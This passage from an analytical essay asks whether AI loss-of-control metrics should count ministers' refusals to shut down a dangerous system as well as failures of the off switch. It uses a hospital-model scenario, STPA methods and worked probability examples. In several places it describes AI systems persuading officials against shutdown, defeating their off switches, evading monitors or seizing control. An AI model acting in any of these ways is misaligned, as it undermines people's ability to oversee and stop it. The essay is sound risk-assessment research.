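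Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, discuss whether someone can think she is 70 percent likely to do something while she is still deciding whether to do it. The view that she can't is called "deliberation crowds out prediction". One argument for it starts from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's idea that we can measure how strongly a person believes something by the bets she will accept. A bet on tomorrow's weather reveals how likely she thinks rain is. But suppose someone offers a minister £1,000 if he refuses the shutdown and nothing if he orders it. Because the minister decides the outcome, the bet adds £1,000 to the rewards of refusing and doesn't reveal how likely he thinks a refusal is.

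In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rebuts many of the main arguments for the view and suggests uses for such probabilities. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) replies that Hájek overlooks the view's most plausible version. Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. They show how easily the answer can change by imagining an agent who carries a digital assistant that keeps its own probabilities for what he will do. Together they have a forecast, even if the agent alone doesn't.

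Governments often have officials who, much like that assistant, estimate what the cabinet will do, so the narrow side can't say that the forecast is impossible. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, says that he doesn't regard such probabilities as contradictory without further assumptions. He claims only that they play "no useful role in deliberation". According to Liu and Price, James Joyce, who rejects the stronger view, likewise thinks that a rational person may, while deciding, ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. This weaker claim is enough to justify leaving the 60 percent forecast out of the ministers' briefing.

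The argument from prediction isn't enough to keep refused shutdowns out of a metric, because it applies only to a choice that someone is making now. Ramsey allowed that people can predict their own future actions, asking "Shall I be able to keep it up?", provided they view their future self from the outside. Most risk assessments take place long before anyone has to decide on a shutdown. A government that is still considering whether to adopt the hospital model can ask how likely it would be to refuse to shut the model down in three years' time. If the answer is alarming, it can give the regulator the power to order a shutdown, or decide not to adopt the model. The argument is therefore an objection only to using a wide metric to advise ministers on a shutdown they are already considering.

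### Remedies and missing data

The last argument is practical. Inability calls for engineering, such as a more reliable off switch or better barriers to stop a model from copying itself. Unwillingness calls for laws and institutions, such as a legal duty to act on the regulator's findings or a fund to pay suppliers during a shutdown. With a single figure that combines the two, a safety team would know very little about which to work on.

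This is a good argument against publishing only a combined figure, but it gives no reason to leave refusals out. Different remedies justify separate figures for refusals and inability, though the remedies partly overlap. A fallback to paper records and telephone orders would make ministers more willing to order a shutdown, much as Gruetzemacher argues of spare supplies, and would help engineers take the model offline cleanly. A team that looked only at inability would undervalue the fallback.

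The objection about data is harder to answer. Engineers can test a shutdown mechanism repeatedly and count how often it fails, but they can't repeatedly test whether a government would order a shutdown in a real emergency. Ministers who promise in a drill to give the order may behave differently when it would disrupt real hospitals. On this view, a figure for political will would be a guess, and adding it to a carefully tested engineering figure would make the total less reliable.

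Researchers who study conflict and competition face much the same problem. Adversarial risk analysis is a method for advising one party when the outcome depends partly on what another party decides. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* that the probability of the other party's choice is in practice "the most difficult quantity to obtain". Methods for estimating the consequences of each pair of choices are mature by comparison.

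They estimate the difficult probability anyway. The simplest way is to use historical data, expert opinion or both. Otherwise the analyst can model how the other party reasons. In one of their examples, Daphne and Apollo are bidding for a rare book. Daphne has never seen Apollo bid and doesn't know what the book is worth to him, but she thinks it is between $140 and $200, and most probably about $170. Her model of his reasoning implies he will bid 90 percent of that value, so she expects a bid between $126 and $180, most probably about $153.

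For more complicated choices, Banks and colleagues use simulation. In the hospital case, the analyst would start with a range of plausible assumptions about what ministers believe and care about, including how much weight they give to cancelled operations, angry suppliers and the regulator's warning. A computer would draw one set of assumptions from that range, work out whether a government that fit them would order the shutdown, and repeat this many times. If the simulated government refused in 640 of 1,000 runs, the estimated probability of refusal would be 64 percent.

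Although the method was designed for opponents, and the government isn't the regulator's enemy, Banks and colleagues also apply it to an employee who wants a raise and has to work out what the boss values. A regulator asking for a shutdown is in a similar position. They warn that all their methods take significant effort, and that the analyst may not know how the other party makes decisions. A cabinet might weigh the consequences carefully, wait for another country to act first, or follow the prime minister, so an honest estimate of the probability of refusal would often be a wide range.

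Data are also missing on the inability to shut a system down. Engineers can test whether today's off switch works, but they have no failure rate for switching off a system far more capable than any they have tested. If missing data were a reason to exclude refusals, it would also be a reason to exclude much of what supporters of a narrow metric want to count. Political decisions at least have some precedents in other industries, such as the American nuclear regulator's decision to let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running past a proposed inspection deadline. A handful of such cases can't supply a failure rate, but leaving refusals out of the calculation amounts to setting their probability at zero, which is probably worse than a rough estimate.

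## The argument that leaving refusals out hides the likeliest pathway

Supporters of a wide metric would want the headline figure to include refusals, rather than a separate rough estimate, because they suspect that refusal is the most likely reason a needed shutdown would not happen. Systems engineers and writers on AI risk have already published much of this argument.

### A switch that nobody presses

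A safeguard protects people only if someone uses it. A patient who receives the wrong medicine is harmed just as much if nobody used the shutdown switch as if the switch was broken.

The narrow side would reply that ministers who refuse today can change their minds tomorrow, whereas a broken switch can't be used at all. But engineers can sometimes repair a switch, and how much a change of mind helps depends on how quickly the danger grows. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each week that the ministers relent. Their refusal then has about a two-in-three chance of lasting four weeks, but less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a year. The working switch is therefore a real protection if the harm would take a year to arrive, but if it would take a month, the switch will probably go unused until it is too late. A late shutdown may still prevent further damage, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*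 points out, but it doesn't undo effects that have already spread to other systems.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that write code inside the company that developed them. They say people have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. One of their examples is a safety team that shuts an agent down only after it has produced dangerous output. The team may have seen the need at once, but the company's decision process took too long.

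Counting a slow shutdown procedure as loss of control comes close to counting a refusal, because the switch works and the organisation is at fault. A cabinet that asks for another month of study could do the same damage. But the definition concerns what people *can* do in time, and a team waiting for permission is in a different position from the ministers who withhold it.

### How systems engineers treat a missing order

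Safety engineers who use STPA already ask what happens if nobody gives a necessary command. The method is based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that fault trees and standard PRA rely on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. Fault trees work best when an accident starts with a part that breaks. In STAMP, an accident happens when the people or devices controlling a system fail to keep it within its safety constraints, which can happen even when every part works as its designers intended.

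STPA has four steps, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out in their *STPA Handbook*. For the hospital model, they would look roughly like this:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as patients' deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a model acting outside its instructions.
2. They draw the control structure. Ministers direct the operator, the operator's engineers send commands to the model, and reports travel back up.
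3. They take each command and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. They look for the reasons each unsafe case might occur.

For the third step, *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four ways a hazard can arise: nobody gives the command, giving it causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. The ministers' refusal is an example of the first. Ordering a shutdown but restarting the model after one quiet week would be an example of the last.

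For the fourth step, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* lists reasons specific to AI. One is that the people in charge recognise they should take a system offline but are unwilling to do so because of dependency. The dependency can be economic, if an organisation would lose revenue or its lead over competitors, or operational, if essential services would suffer. It can also be political, when powerful investors resist limits on their returns, or psychological, when people who have staked money and reputation on a project find it hard to admit that it has gone wrong.

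The hospital government gives an operational reason for refusing, but the other kinds of reason may also be influencing it. A health minister who campaigned on the model's success has a psychological reason to doubt the regulator, which paper records and telephone orders won't remove. An analyst who accepted the official explanation might therefore overestimate how much a manual fallback would help.

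This is the closest published work comes to listing a refused shutdown as a pathway to loss of control. However, the paper provides a list of causes rather than a metric. It gives no probabilities and describes the list as preliminary. It also covers only a simple arrangement in which people, such as a service provider's employees, control a system directly. It leaves the layers above them, such as managers and regulators, for later work, and the hospital's ministers belong to those layers.

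Leveson would probably object to using STPA to support a number. In *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees* (2024), she reviews the tasks in a US military safety standard and marks risk assessment as "impossible". So supporters of a wide metric can hardly cite her method as authority for a probability she doesn't think anyone can calculate.

STAMP's idea of lost control is also too broad for this purpose. If a system is out of control whenever it leaves its safety constraints, the term covers a ferry that sails with its bow doors open and almost everything else that has an accident. STPA does show that a withheld order is a normal subject for safety engineers, so the narrow side can't dismiss it as mere politics. The paper's classification also gives some support to reporting the two problems separately, because it puts commands that nobody gives under one type of scenario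 and commands that the system doesn't carry out under another.

### When the system helps cause the refusal

Supporters of a narrow metric want engineers to estimate what the AI system will do and someone else to estimate whether ministers will refuse to shut it down. This division works only if the ministers' decision depends little on the system.

Officials at the UK's Foreign Office asked a writer the question that became the title of an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Can't we just unplug it?* The essay answers with six properties that make a system hard to switch off. Some are technical, such as having no single point of failure, but one of them, dependence, is largely social. Once people have built valuable things on top of a system, removing it damages those things, just as a bank can be too big to fail. The people harmed then have a reason to fight the shutdown. The author therefore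 asks who the "we" doing the unplugging would be.

In the hospital case, suppliers want the model to keep paying their invoices, managers have cut the staff who used to do its work, and patients are halfway through treatment. All of them could lobby against a shutdown without being fond of the model.

In other cases, people may oppose a shutdown because they are fond of the system. The essay's author expects early pressure against unplugging to come perhaps as much from emotional attachment to AI systems and concern for their welfare as from economic dependence. The author thinks the concern for welfare is misplaced for present systems but adds that nobody knows. Few people will grow attached to a program that schedules deliveries, but a government that tried to withdraw a popular AI companion might face public opposition. The essay also lists persuasive messaging and legal protection among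 the defences that could keep a system from being switched off.

Companies and states can add to the pressure even if no AI system is plotting anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which firms that profit from replacing people with AI use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which makes them wealthier. It also compares a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to one that lives on oil. A state funded this way needs less from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them, including those who want a system switched off.

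Dependence alone isn't a loss of control. People also depend on electricity, and nobody thinks the power grid has escaped human control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the same comparison to raise a concern, that shutting off AI could become as damaging as shutting off the grid. The danger comes from depending on a system that, unlike the grid, might start pursuing something its operators never asked for.

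Responsibility is a harder problem for those who would count politically blocked shutdowns. If the model talks a minister out of a shutdown, it has undermined human control much as published definitions describe. If suppliers talk the minister out of it, that is ordinary lobbying, and the managers who cut their staff did so by choice. A metric meant to assign blame to AI systems should treat these cases differently.

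For estimating risk, who is to blame for a refusal matters less than whether refusals become more likely as models become more dangerous. A more capable model is more useful, so people come to depend on it more, and it is probably also more persuasive and harder to stop. The chance of a refusal is therefore likely to rise with the danger, and engineers who assume that ministers will always order a shutdown will make their largest errors on the most capable systems.

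### From unwillingness to inability

A refusal to shut a system down can also become an inability to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes an organisation that keeps its legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but finds it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. On this account, control depends on whether people could take back the work in practice, not on their nominal right to do so. Chin and colleagues similarly describe humanity losing control through an accumulation of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational.

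Several writers explain how this might happen. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a loop in which people who rely on AI lose skills and then have to rely on it more. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the loss can begin before AI takes over the work, because people stop training for jobs they expect it to do. Competition makes it hard for any one firm to hold back, since firms that keep strict human oversight may fall behind. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) adds critical thinking and decision-making to the skills people could lose, and ministers would need both to judge a regulator's warning.

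Suppose the government in the hospital example refuses a shutdown this year, while the clerks who used to arrange deliveries by telephone still work in the hospitals. Five years later, most of them have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and the wholesalers have closed their order desks. A shutdown would now cause many months of disruption instead of weeks. The engineers could still stop the model in an afternoon, but the ministers' claim that the country *cannot* turn it off is much more convincing than it was.

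*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) calls the point of no return the "reversibility threshold". Beyond it, rebuilding human expertise would take such large and sustained investment that institutions could no longer justify it. The paper leaves open where the threshold lies for any real system. Even past the threshold, rebuilding would be physically possible but people would be unwilling to fund it, so the threshold doesn't clearly separate unwillingness from inability.

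The drift isn't inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points to independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures as ways to make a shutdown less disruptive. It also cautions that failing to recover for some period doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* recommends audits because organisations grow complacent when nothing has gone wrong, and an auditor could ask each hospital to run for a day without the model. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. That fraction wouldn't give a probability of refusal, but a steep rise would be a reason to check whether people could still take back control of those decisions.

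The drift argument for a wide metric also has a problem. If a refusal this year makes inability more likely in five years, a careful narrow metric that looks five years ahead will already include that effect, and adding the refusal to the total could count the same catastrophe twice. The possibility of drift is therefore a good reason for analysts to model refusals whichever metric they use, though how much it changes the figures depends on rates that nobody seems to have measured. It also counts heavily against a metric that only tests whether shutdown is possible today, but it gives less support to adding refusals to the total.

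### What a narrow metric would reward

If governments or customers start to judge AI developers by a loss-of-control metric, developers will try to improve their scores. Under a narrow metric, they would get credit for installing an off switch even if nobody would ever use it. This argument is a reconstruction.

Suppose the hospital model's developer can afford only one improvement. A second off switch would cut the chance of a failed shutdown from 5 to 1 percent. A manual fallback for the hospitals wouldn't change the switch, but it would cut the chance that ministers refuse a shutdown from 60 to 40 percent. On a narrow metric, the second switch reduces the risk by four-fifths, while the fallback leaves it unchanged.

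Before either improvement, the model has a 62 percent chance of continuing to run after the regulator has called for a shutdown. The second switch lowers that chance to 60.4 percent, and the fallback lowers it to 43 percent. A metric that leaves refusals out would still give the developer a better score for the second switch, even though the fallback is much more useful.

The switch could make matters worse by reassuring people. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* calls a similar effect "legitimacy laundering". Institutions set up formal registers where people can object to automated decisions, appear to take the objections seriously, and gain enough legitimacy to delegate more to machines. Similarly, a minister might cite the off switch's excellent test record when extending the model to intensive care.

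Developers have some influence over whether a shutdown is politically blocked, though they could fairly complain about losing marks for the timidity of a cabinet they don't control. They can decline to supply a country that has no manual fallback, and they can settle in advance who within their own company may withdraw a model. Carlucci and colleagues used published safety frameworks, system cards and regulations to piece together how a generic developer governs its internal use of AI, and found a gap on this second point. The documents mention pausing or restricting AI systems but name nobody with the authority to do it. They name someone who may expand a deployment but nobody who may reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have such people without saying so in public.

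A wide metric would also create bad incentives. A government can easily pledge to act on the regulator's next warning, and if analysts took the pledge at face value, their estimate of the chance of refusal would fall even though nothing else had changed. Analysts would need evidence that is harder to fake, such as a funded fallback, a successful drill or a record of ministers accepting advice even when it had downsides.

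### Whether refusal is the likeliest pathway

Nobody appears to have estimated what share of loss-of-control pathways involve a refusal. "Likeliest" is therefore a conjecture, and supporters of a wide metric should say so.

The researchers best placed to make such an estimate have avoided doing so. Carlucci and colleagues argue that there is no established way to break loss of control into steps that analysts could quantify, and that tests of models' tendencies are too immature to supply reliable inputs. They don't rank the hazards they identify, because likelihoods drawn from public documents would look better grounded than they are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists six factors behind the capacity to intervene but doesn't specify how they combine.

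It is still possible to work out what would have to be true. Let *f* be the chance that no working means of stopping the system exists, and *r* the chance that officials who know of the danger refuse to order a shutdown. If the two are independent, which they probably aren't, the chance of refusing a shutdown that would have worked is *r*(1 − *f*). This is greater than the chance of inability when:

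*r* > *f* / (1 − *f*)

If a shutdown switch fails 5 percent of the time, refusal to use a working switch becomes more likely than inability once officials refuse more than about 5.3 percent of the time. That is a low threshold, given how much a shutdown could cost. But if a system could defeat its switch half the time, refusals of a working shutdown could never be more common than inability, even if officials refused every time. The claim that refusal is the likeliest pathway is therefore more plausible for dangerous systems that are easy to stop than for highly capable systems that could resist being switched off.

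Refusals may also be less common than failures to detect the danger. Suppose people detect only half of all dangerous systems, officials refuse to shut down 60 percent of those, and the switch fails 5 percent of the time. Refusals of a working shutdown then make up 28.5 percent of all cases, compared with the 50 percent that nobody detects. Even a wide metric would leave out the undetected cases where the switch would have worked, because they involve neither inability nor refusal. Better monitoring would reduce the number of undetected cases, but it would also bring more cases before officials, so refusals would make up a larger share of the total.

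## How much the choice changes the numbers: a worked example

Better monitoring brings more dangers to officials' attention, so a comparison of the metrics has to start from the dangers that people have already detected. Let *f* now be the number of times a year that someone detects a danger calling for a shutdown. Let *a* be the probability that the means of shutdown work, and *w* the probability that officials order the shutdown in time, given that the means work. Then:

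- narrow metric = *f*(1 − *a*)
- refusals of a working shutdown = *f* · *a*(1 − *w*)
- wide metric = *f*(1 − *aw*)

The wide metric is the sum of the other two. Here "works" comes before "ordered", the reverse of their order in the earlier event tree. If officials refuse a shutdown that would have failed anyway, the case counts only as inability, so no case counts twice.

The inputs below are invented, so the example shows only how the metrics change with them. Suppose a country detects one such danger a century, so *f* is 0.01 a year. The means of shutdown work 95 percent of the time, and ministers order a working shutdown 70 percent of the time.

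| Case | *a* | *w* | Narrow | Refusals | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.00050 | 0.00285 | 0.00335 |
| Better switch | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.00010 | 0.00297 | 0.00307 |
| Readier ministers | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.00050 | 0.00095 | 0.00145 |

At the starting values, the narrow metric is one failure in 2,000 years and the wide metric is one in about 300. The better switch cuts the narrow metric by 80 percent but the wide one by only about 8 percent. Making ministers more ready to order a shutdown leaves the narrow metric unchanged and cuts the wide one by about 57 percent.

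The better switch also raises the refusal figure slightly, because some of the shutdowns ministers refuse would now work if ordered. Someone who saw only that figure might think the ministers had become more timid.

The comparison slightly favours the ministers, since they improve by 20 percentage points and the switch by only 4. The effects per point are similar, with each extra point on *w* lowering the wide metric by 0.000095 and each extra point on *a* lowering it by 0.00007. But the switch has less room to improve, and even a perfect one would leave the wide metric at 0.003.

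### Refusals that don't last

The candidate metric from the first section covers only *irrecoverable* loss, so it needs a rule for refusals that officials later reverse. It could count a refusal only if the means of shutdown disappear before officials change their minds. For example, the hospital model might become able to defeat its switch while the cabinet was still waiting for another report.

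Let *r* now be the yearly rate at which officials reverse their refusals, and *m* the rate at which the means of shutdown are lost. If both rates stay constant, the means disappear first with probability *m*/(*m* + *r*). Suppose *r* is 2 a year, so that a refusal would last six months on average if nothing else happened, and *m* is 0.5 a year, so that the means would last two years on average. Then 0.5/2.5, or one refusal in five, becomes permanent. A metric that counts only permanent loss gives:

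*f*(1 − *a*) + *f* · *a*(1 − *w*) · *m*/(*m* + *r*) = 0.0005 + 0.00285 × 0.2 = 0.00107

This figure is about twice the narrow metric and a third of the wide one. It counts every failed switch as permanent, although engineers might repair some of them. It also probably gives refusals too little weight. Ministers who have defended a refusal in public may find it harder to reverse over time, and the country may come to depend on the model more, so *r* would fall during a long refusal.

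A worse problem with the rule is that the harm may come before either event. If the harm arrives at a rate of 1 a year, about 57 percent of refusals end with a change of mind, 14 percent with the loss of the means, and 29 percent with the harm itself. Because some refusals end in harm before they can become permanent, the permanent-loss figure falls from 0.00107 to about 0.00091, and a more dangerous system gets a better score.

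An analyst could fix this by counting refusals that end in either harm or the loss of the means. If *h* is the rate at which harm arrives, the share of refusals to count is (*h* + *m*)/(*h* + *m* + *r*). Assuming that harm always follows eventually once people can't stop the system, the totals are:

| Average time until harm | Cases a year that lead to harm |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.00116 |
| 1 year | 0.00172 |
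| 1 month | 0.00296 |
| 1 week | 0.00325 |

The permanent-loss figure, 0.00107, is close to the true value when harm is slow, and the wide metric's figure, 0.00335, is close when harm is fast. The narrow metric's figure is less than half the true value in every row.

### Inputs that move together

So far the example has treated the switch and the ministers as independent, the kind of assumption that Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. They explain that modellers make it anyway because the number of possible correlations grows quickly, from ten pairs in a model with five parameters to 45 in a model with ten. The example already has six parameters (*f*, *a*, *w*, *r*, *m* and *h*) and therefore 15 pairs, and nobody has data on any of them.

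Suppose half of all detected dangers involve systems that a country could easily do without, with *a* at 0.99 and *w* at 0.90. The other half involve systems like the hospital model, with *a* at 0.91 and *w* at 0.50. The averages are still 0.95 and 0.70, but the wide metric falls slightly to 0.00327 because the failures now overlap more. The systems that ministers are more likely to refuse to stop are also more likely to have a broken switch, and the metric counts a case with both failures only once.

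The correlation barely changes the total, but it greatly changes the estimates for individual systems. The chance that a needed shutdown doesn't happen is about 11 percent for the dispensable systems and about 55 percent for the others. An analyst who applied the 33.5 percent average to the hospital model would be much too optimistic.

Both inputs may also fall over time, as a country hands more work to more capable systems. If *a* drops to 0.80 and *w* to 0.40, the narrow metric rises from 0.0005 to 0.002 and the wide one from 0.00335 to 0.0068. The narrow metric quadruples while the wide one roughly doubles, so the narrow metric would work well as an alarm in this case. It would still leave out refusals, which add 0.0048 a year, and it would not rise if willingness fell while the switch stayed reliable.

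Most current risk models are snapshots, which Jackson and colleagues list as a related weakness. They suggest either building change over time into a model, which adds still more parameters, or keeping the model simple and revising it often. The second option seems better for a shutdown metric, because re-estimating *w* whenever a hospital closes its manual ordering desk is much easier than forecasting the closures.

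### A rough estimate added to a careful one

Supporters of a narrow metric can fairly point out that *w* would be far less certain than *a*. Suppose repeated tests put *a* between 0.93 and 0.97, while experts can say only that *w* is between 0.30 and 0.95. The narrow metric then ranges from 0.0003 to 0.0007. With *a* held at 0.95, the wide metric ranges from about 0.001 to 0.007. The uncertainty in *w* is so large that careful testing of the switch makes almost no difference to the total.

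That is a reason to show the two parts separately, but even at the most optimistic value of *w*, the wide figure is nearly double the narrow one.

The narrow metric would not be precise either, because it also depends on *f*. If experts could only place *f* between 0.003 and 0.03, the narrow metric would vary tenfold no matter how well the engineers had tested the switch. It may also be unclear what to count. Carlucci and colleagues object that event trees assume an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Murray and colleagues don't claim their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects. A country that slowly became unable to do without its hospital model might never have a particular day on which to record a detected danger.

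Some conclusions still hold. The share of the wide metric that comes from refusals doesn't depend on *f*, which cancels out. With *a* at 0.95, that share is about 49 percent when *w* is 0.95 and 93 percent when *w* is 0.30. So an analyst who knew almost nothing about the ministers could still say that refusals were nearly as serious a problem as the switch, if not more so. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still identify the same intervention as the most helpful, and that this agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy.

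### Whether published models include the decision to stop

Existing models of AI risk mostly don't have a *w*. The nearest thing to it in an early fault tree is in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), which maps how an AI that repeatedly improves itself might seize control from humanity. In that tree, containment of a superintelligent system fails if the system escapes or if its developers never contained it. They might not contain it because they have no means to, think containment wouldn't work, or want the system to win a decisive advantage. One box therefore covers both inability and unwillingness. The tree has no probabilities, but anyone who added them would have to split that box to learn whether engineering or persuasion would help more.

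Barrett and Baum's diagram includes review boards, which can recommend that a risky project stop work or that its funders stop paying. The boards are decision nodes with no probability attached. That suits a government deciding whether to set up a board, but a neighbouring country would want to know how often developers ignore the board, and the diagram has no separate node for that.

*Human Control* (2023) separates the two steps much more cleanly. Its formal model of the shutdown problem has one variable for whether a human requests a shutdown and another for whether the system, along with any subagents it has created, actually stops. These correspond closely to *w* and *a*. The model is designed to study the AI's decision, so it treats the human's request as a result of the circumstances. It doesn't cover how likely a human is to request a shutdown when doing so would have serious downsides.

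The most developed attempt to measure loss-of-control risk in current models omits the human decision. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score AI models on three factors: misaligned motives, capabilities that could do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They estimate the factors from 29 evaluation tasks and multiply them together, so a model needs all three for a high score. They tested 13 models on 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful goal. The scores predicted the models' average failure rates well (correlation 0.84), but predicted results for individual combinations of model and scenario less well (0.57).

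In those tests, a model failed only if it completed the harmful task *and* the monitor, another AI model, missed it. If the monitor caught it, the case counted as safe. In the worked example, this amounts to setting both *a* and *w* at 1, or assuming that once someone detects the danger, someone stops it. The monitor also reviewed each run only after it had finished, so in a real deployment a shutdown order might come too late even if the minister gave it immediately. These limits don't undermine the score as a measure of how models behave, but it covers only what happens before *f*, so a country with a low score could still have a high wide metric.

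A Monte Carlo fault tree of AI loss of control, posted as a preprint in June 2026 and not peer reviewed, puts the median chance of losing control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8 percent. (A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws each input at random from its plausible range to produce a spread of results.) The tree includes failure probabilities for a hardware failsafe, redundant kill switches and emergency shutdown protocols, but it has no branch for officials who could use them and decline to. Its 90 percent interval, 11.3 to 14.4 percent, is very narrow for a forecast built on so little evidence. Drawing the inputs independently helps narrow the interval, since high and low draws tend to cancel out.

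*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* has the opposite problem, because it includes the decision whether to shut down, but only as part of a larger quantity. It compares the capabilities of AI systems with society's combined capacity to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. Developers, governments and technical systems all contribute to that capacity, so a cabinet unwilling to order a shutdown and a broken shutdown switch would both reduce it. According to the paper, neither side of the comparison has an agreed measure.

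The decision would be easiest to add to Murray and colleagues' method, where a refusal would be one more step in the chain of events. Experts could then give *w* a best guess and a range, as they do for each step of a cyberattack. The mathematics allows this, but modellers have left the decision out because they were studying the machine or an attacker rather than the people with the authority to intervene.

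### Four ways to report the result

An organisation that had estimated all these inputs would still have to choose whether to publish the narrow metric, the wide metric, permanent losses only, or a split report with the two parts and their sum.

| Rule | Result in the example | Predicts harm best when | Easiest way to game it | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.0005 | Officials almost never refuse | Improve the switch and ignore willingness | Engineers |
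| Permanent loss only | 0.00107 | Harm takes years to arrive | Claim that refusals will be brief | Researchers on irreversible catastrophe |
| Wide | 0.00335 | Harm arrives within weeks | Pledge to obey the next warning | Insurers, neighbouring countries |
| Split report | 0.0005 + 0.00285 = 0.00335 | As for the wide metric | Advertise the smaller part | Regulators, developers |

The permanent-loss rule matches the word "irrecoverable" and gives a figure between the extremes, but it is very easy to game. If ministers promise to review every refusal monthly, a generous analyst might treat this as a reversal rate of 12 a year. The figure would then fall from 0.00107 to about 0.0006, barely above the narrow metric, even though ministers might confirm every refusal at every review. The rule also needs two more inputs, *r* and *m*, that are at least as hard to estimate as *w*.

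The wide metric is a better guide for people who will suffer the harm and have no say in the decision. It errs on the high side because it includes refusals that officials reverse in time and refusals that were justified, unless the analyst filters those out with a criterion agreed beforehand. For some purposes, it is better to err high. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting a risk threshold may call for conservative assumptions and upper bounds, while a lower bound may be enough for choosing between safeguards. But the wide metric isn't a true upper bound, because it leaves out undetected dangers.

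Because of that omission, a developer could improve its score under any of the four rules by monitoring less. Suppose 0.02 dangers arise a year and monitors catch half of them, which gives the *f* of 0.01 used so far. If better monitors catch 80 percent, *f* rises to 0.016 and the wide metric rises by 60 percent, to 0.00536, even though the number of dangerous systems that keep running, detected or not, falls by about 30 percent. Reporting the chance of failure *per detected danger*, which is 33.5 percent in the example, would remove most of the incentive to monitor less. That figure should be reported with an estimate of how many dangers the monitors miss.

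Reporting inability and refusal separately seems the best of the four options for most readers. An engineer can use the inability figure, an insurer can use the sum, and a regulator can see which part is larger. Separate figures also make gaming easier to spot, since a developer that buys a second switch can't claim to have reduced refusals. Ministers deciding on a shutdown can set the refusal figure aside and still use the rest.

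The obvious candidates to produce the figures have reasons to keep them low. Jackson and colleagues say developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to play down the risks of their systems. Participants in their workshop wanted the organisations that audit risk models to be separate from those that sell services to developers. The separation would have to go further for *w*, because a government's own safety institute might test the switch very well and still find it awkward to write that its ministers would probably refuse to use it.

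The workshop also favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public sees a model's main findings and only trusted bodies see the detailed parameters. A split report makes that difficult, because anyone who knows *f* can work out the ministers' chance of refusing, 1 − *w*. It equals the refusal part divided by the difference between *f* and the inability part, which here is 0.00285/0.0095, or 30 percent. An organisation that didn't want to publish a named cabinet's chance of refusing could give both parts in order-of-magnitude bands, as the CARMA framework does, and would lose very little because the inputs are so uncertain.

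## What nuclear and aviation risk assessments count

In the worked example, *w* is the chance that people take a protective step when they should. Reactor analysts have estimated a similar probability for control-room operators since the 1970s. Aviation regulators have mostly set numerical targets for equipment and dealt with people and organizations by other means. Neither industry estimates how likely a government is to refuse to act, but both have had to decide how to treat safeguards that work only if somebody uses them.

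### Core damage, whatever the cause

Core damage frequency counts accidents by what happens to the fuel. An event-tree path that ends with an uncovered, overheating core adds to the total whether a pump broke, a technician left a valve shut or an operator waited too long.

Suppose an emergency cooling system fails 1 percent of the time when operators start it, and operators fail to start it in time in 2 percent of emergencies. The chance that the core gets no emergency cooling is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3 percent. A reactor analyst who reported only the 1 percent would leave out most of the risk. The wide metric uses the same calculation, with ministers in place of operators.

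Nuclear risk assessment is the best precedent for a wide metric, but core damage is a physical condition, while the candidate AI metric concerns a human ability. The closer equivalent for AI would be an end state such as "a system that the regulator has found dangerous is still running a week later". A metric built on that end state would include refusals to shut the system down without any argument about what control means. The nuclear precedent gives much less support to counting those refusals as a loss of ability.

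A core damage frequency counts core damage whatever its cause, but it would normally leave out the April 2003 accident at the Paks plant in Hungary, because the fuel wasn't in the core. Workers were cleaning fuel in a tank outside the reactor when the cooling proved inadequate, and 30 fuel elements were severely damaged. *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Ghosh and Apostolakis, 2005) reports that an analysis had shown the water could boil within nine minutes of a loss of cooling, but that there was no evidence anyone had challenged the design.

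### How an operator's inaction gets a probability

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a PRA that estimates how often people will fail at a task. The analyst picks an action that the event tree depends on and finds out how long operators would have, what their instruments would show and what their procedures tell them to do. The analyst then estimates how often operators would fail to realise in time that they need to act, and how often they would realise it but carry out the action wrongly.

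SPAR-H, a method that the NRC uses, starts with a failure probability of 1 in 100 for the diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for the action. The analyst multiplies these by factors for the conditions. High stress doubles both probabilities and moderate complexity doubles them again, to 4 percent for the diagnosis and 0.4 percent for the action, or about 4.4 percent in total. If operators also have barely enough time for the diagnosis, its failure probability rises tenfold to 40 percent. A correction for cases with several bad conditions then lowers it to about 29 percent.

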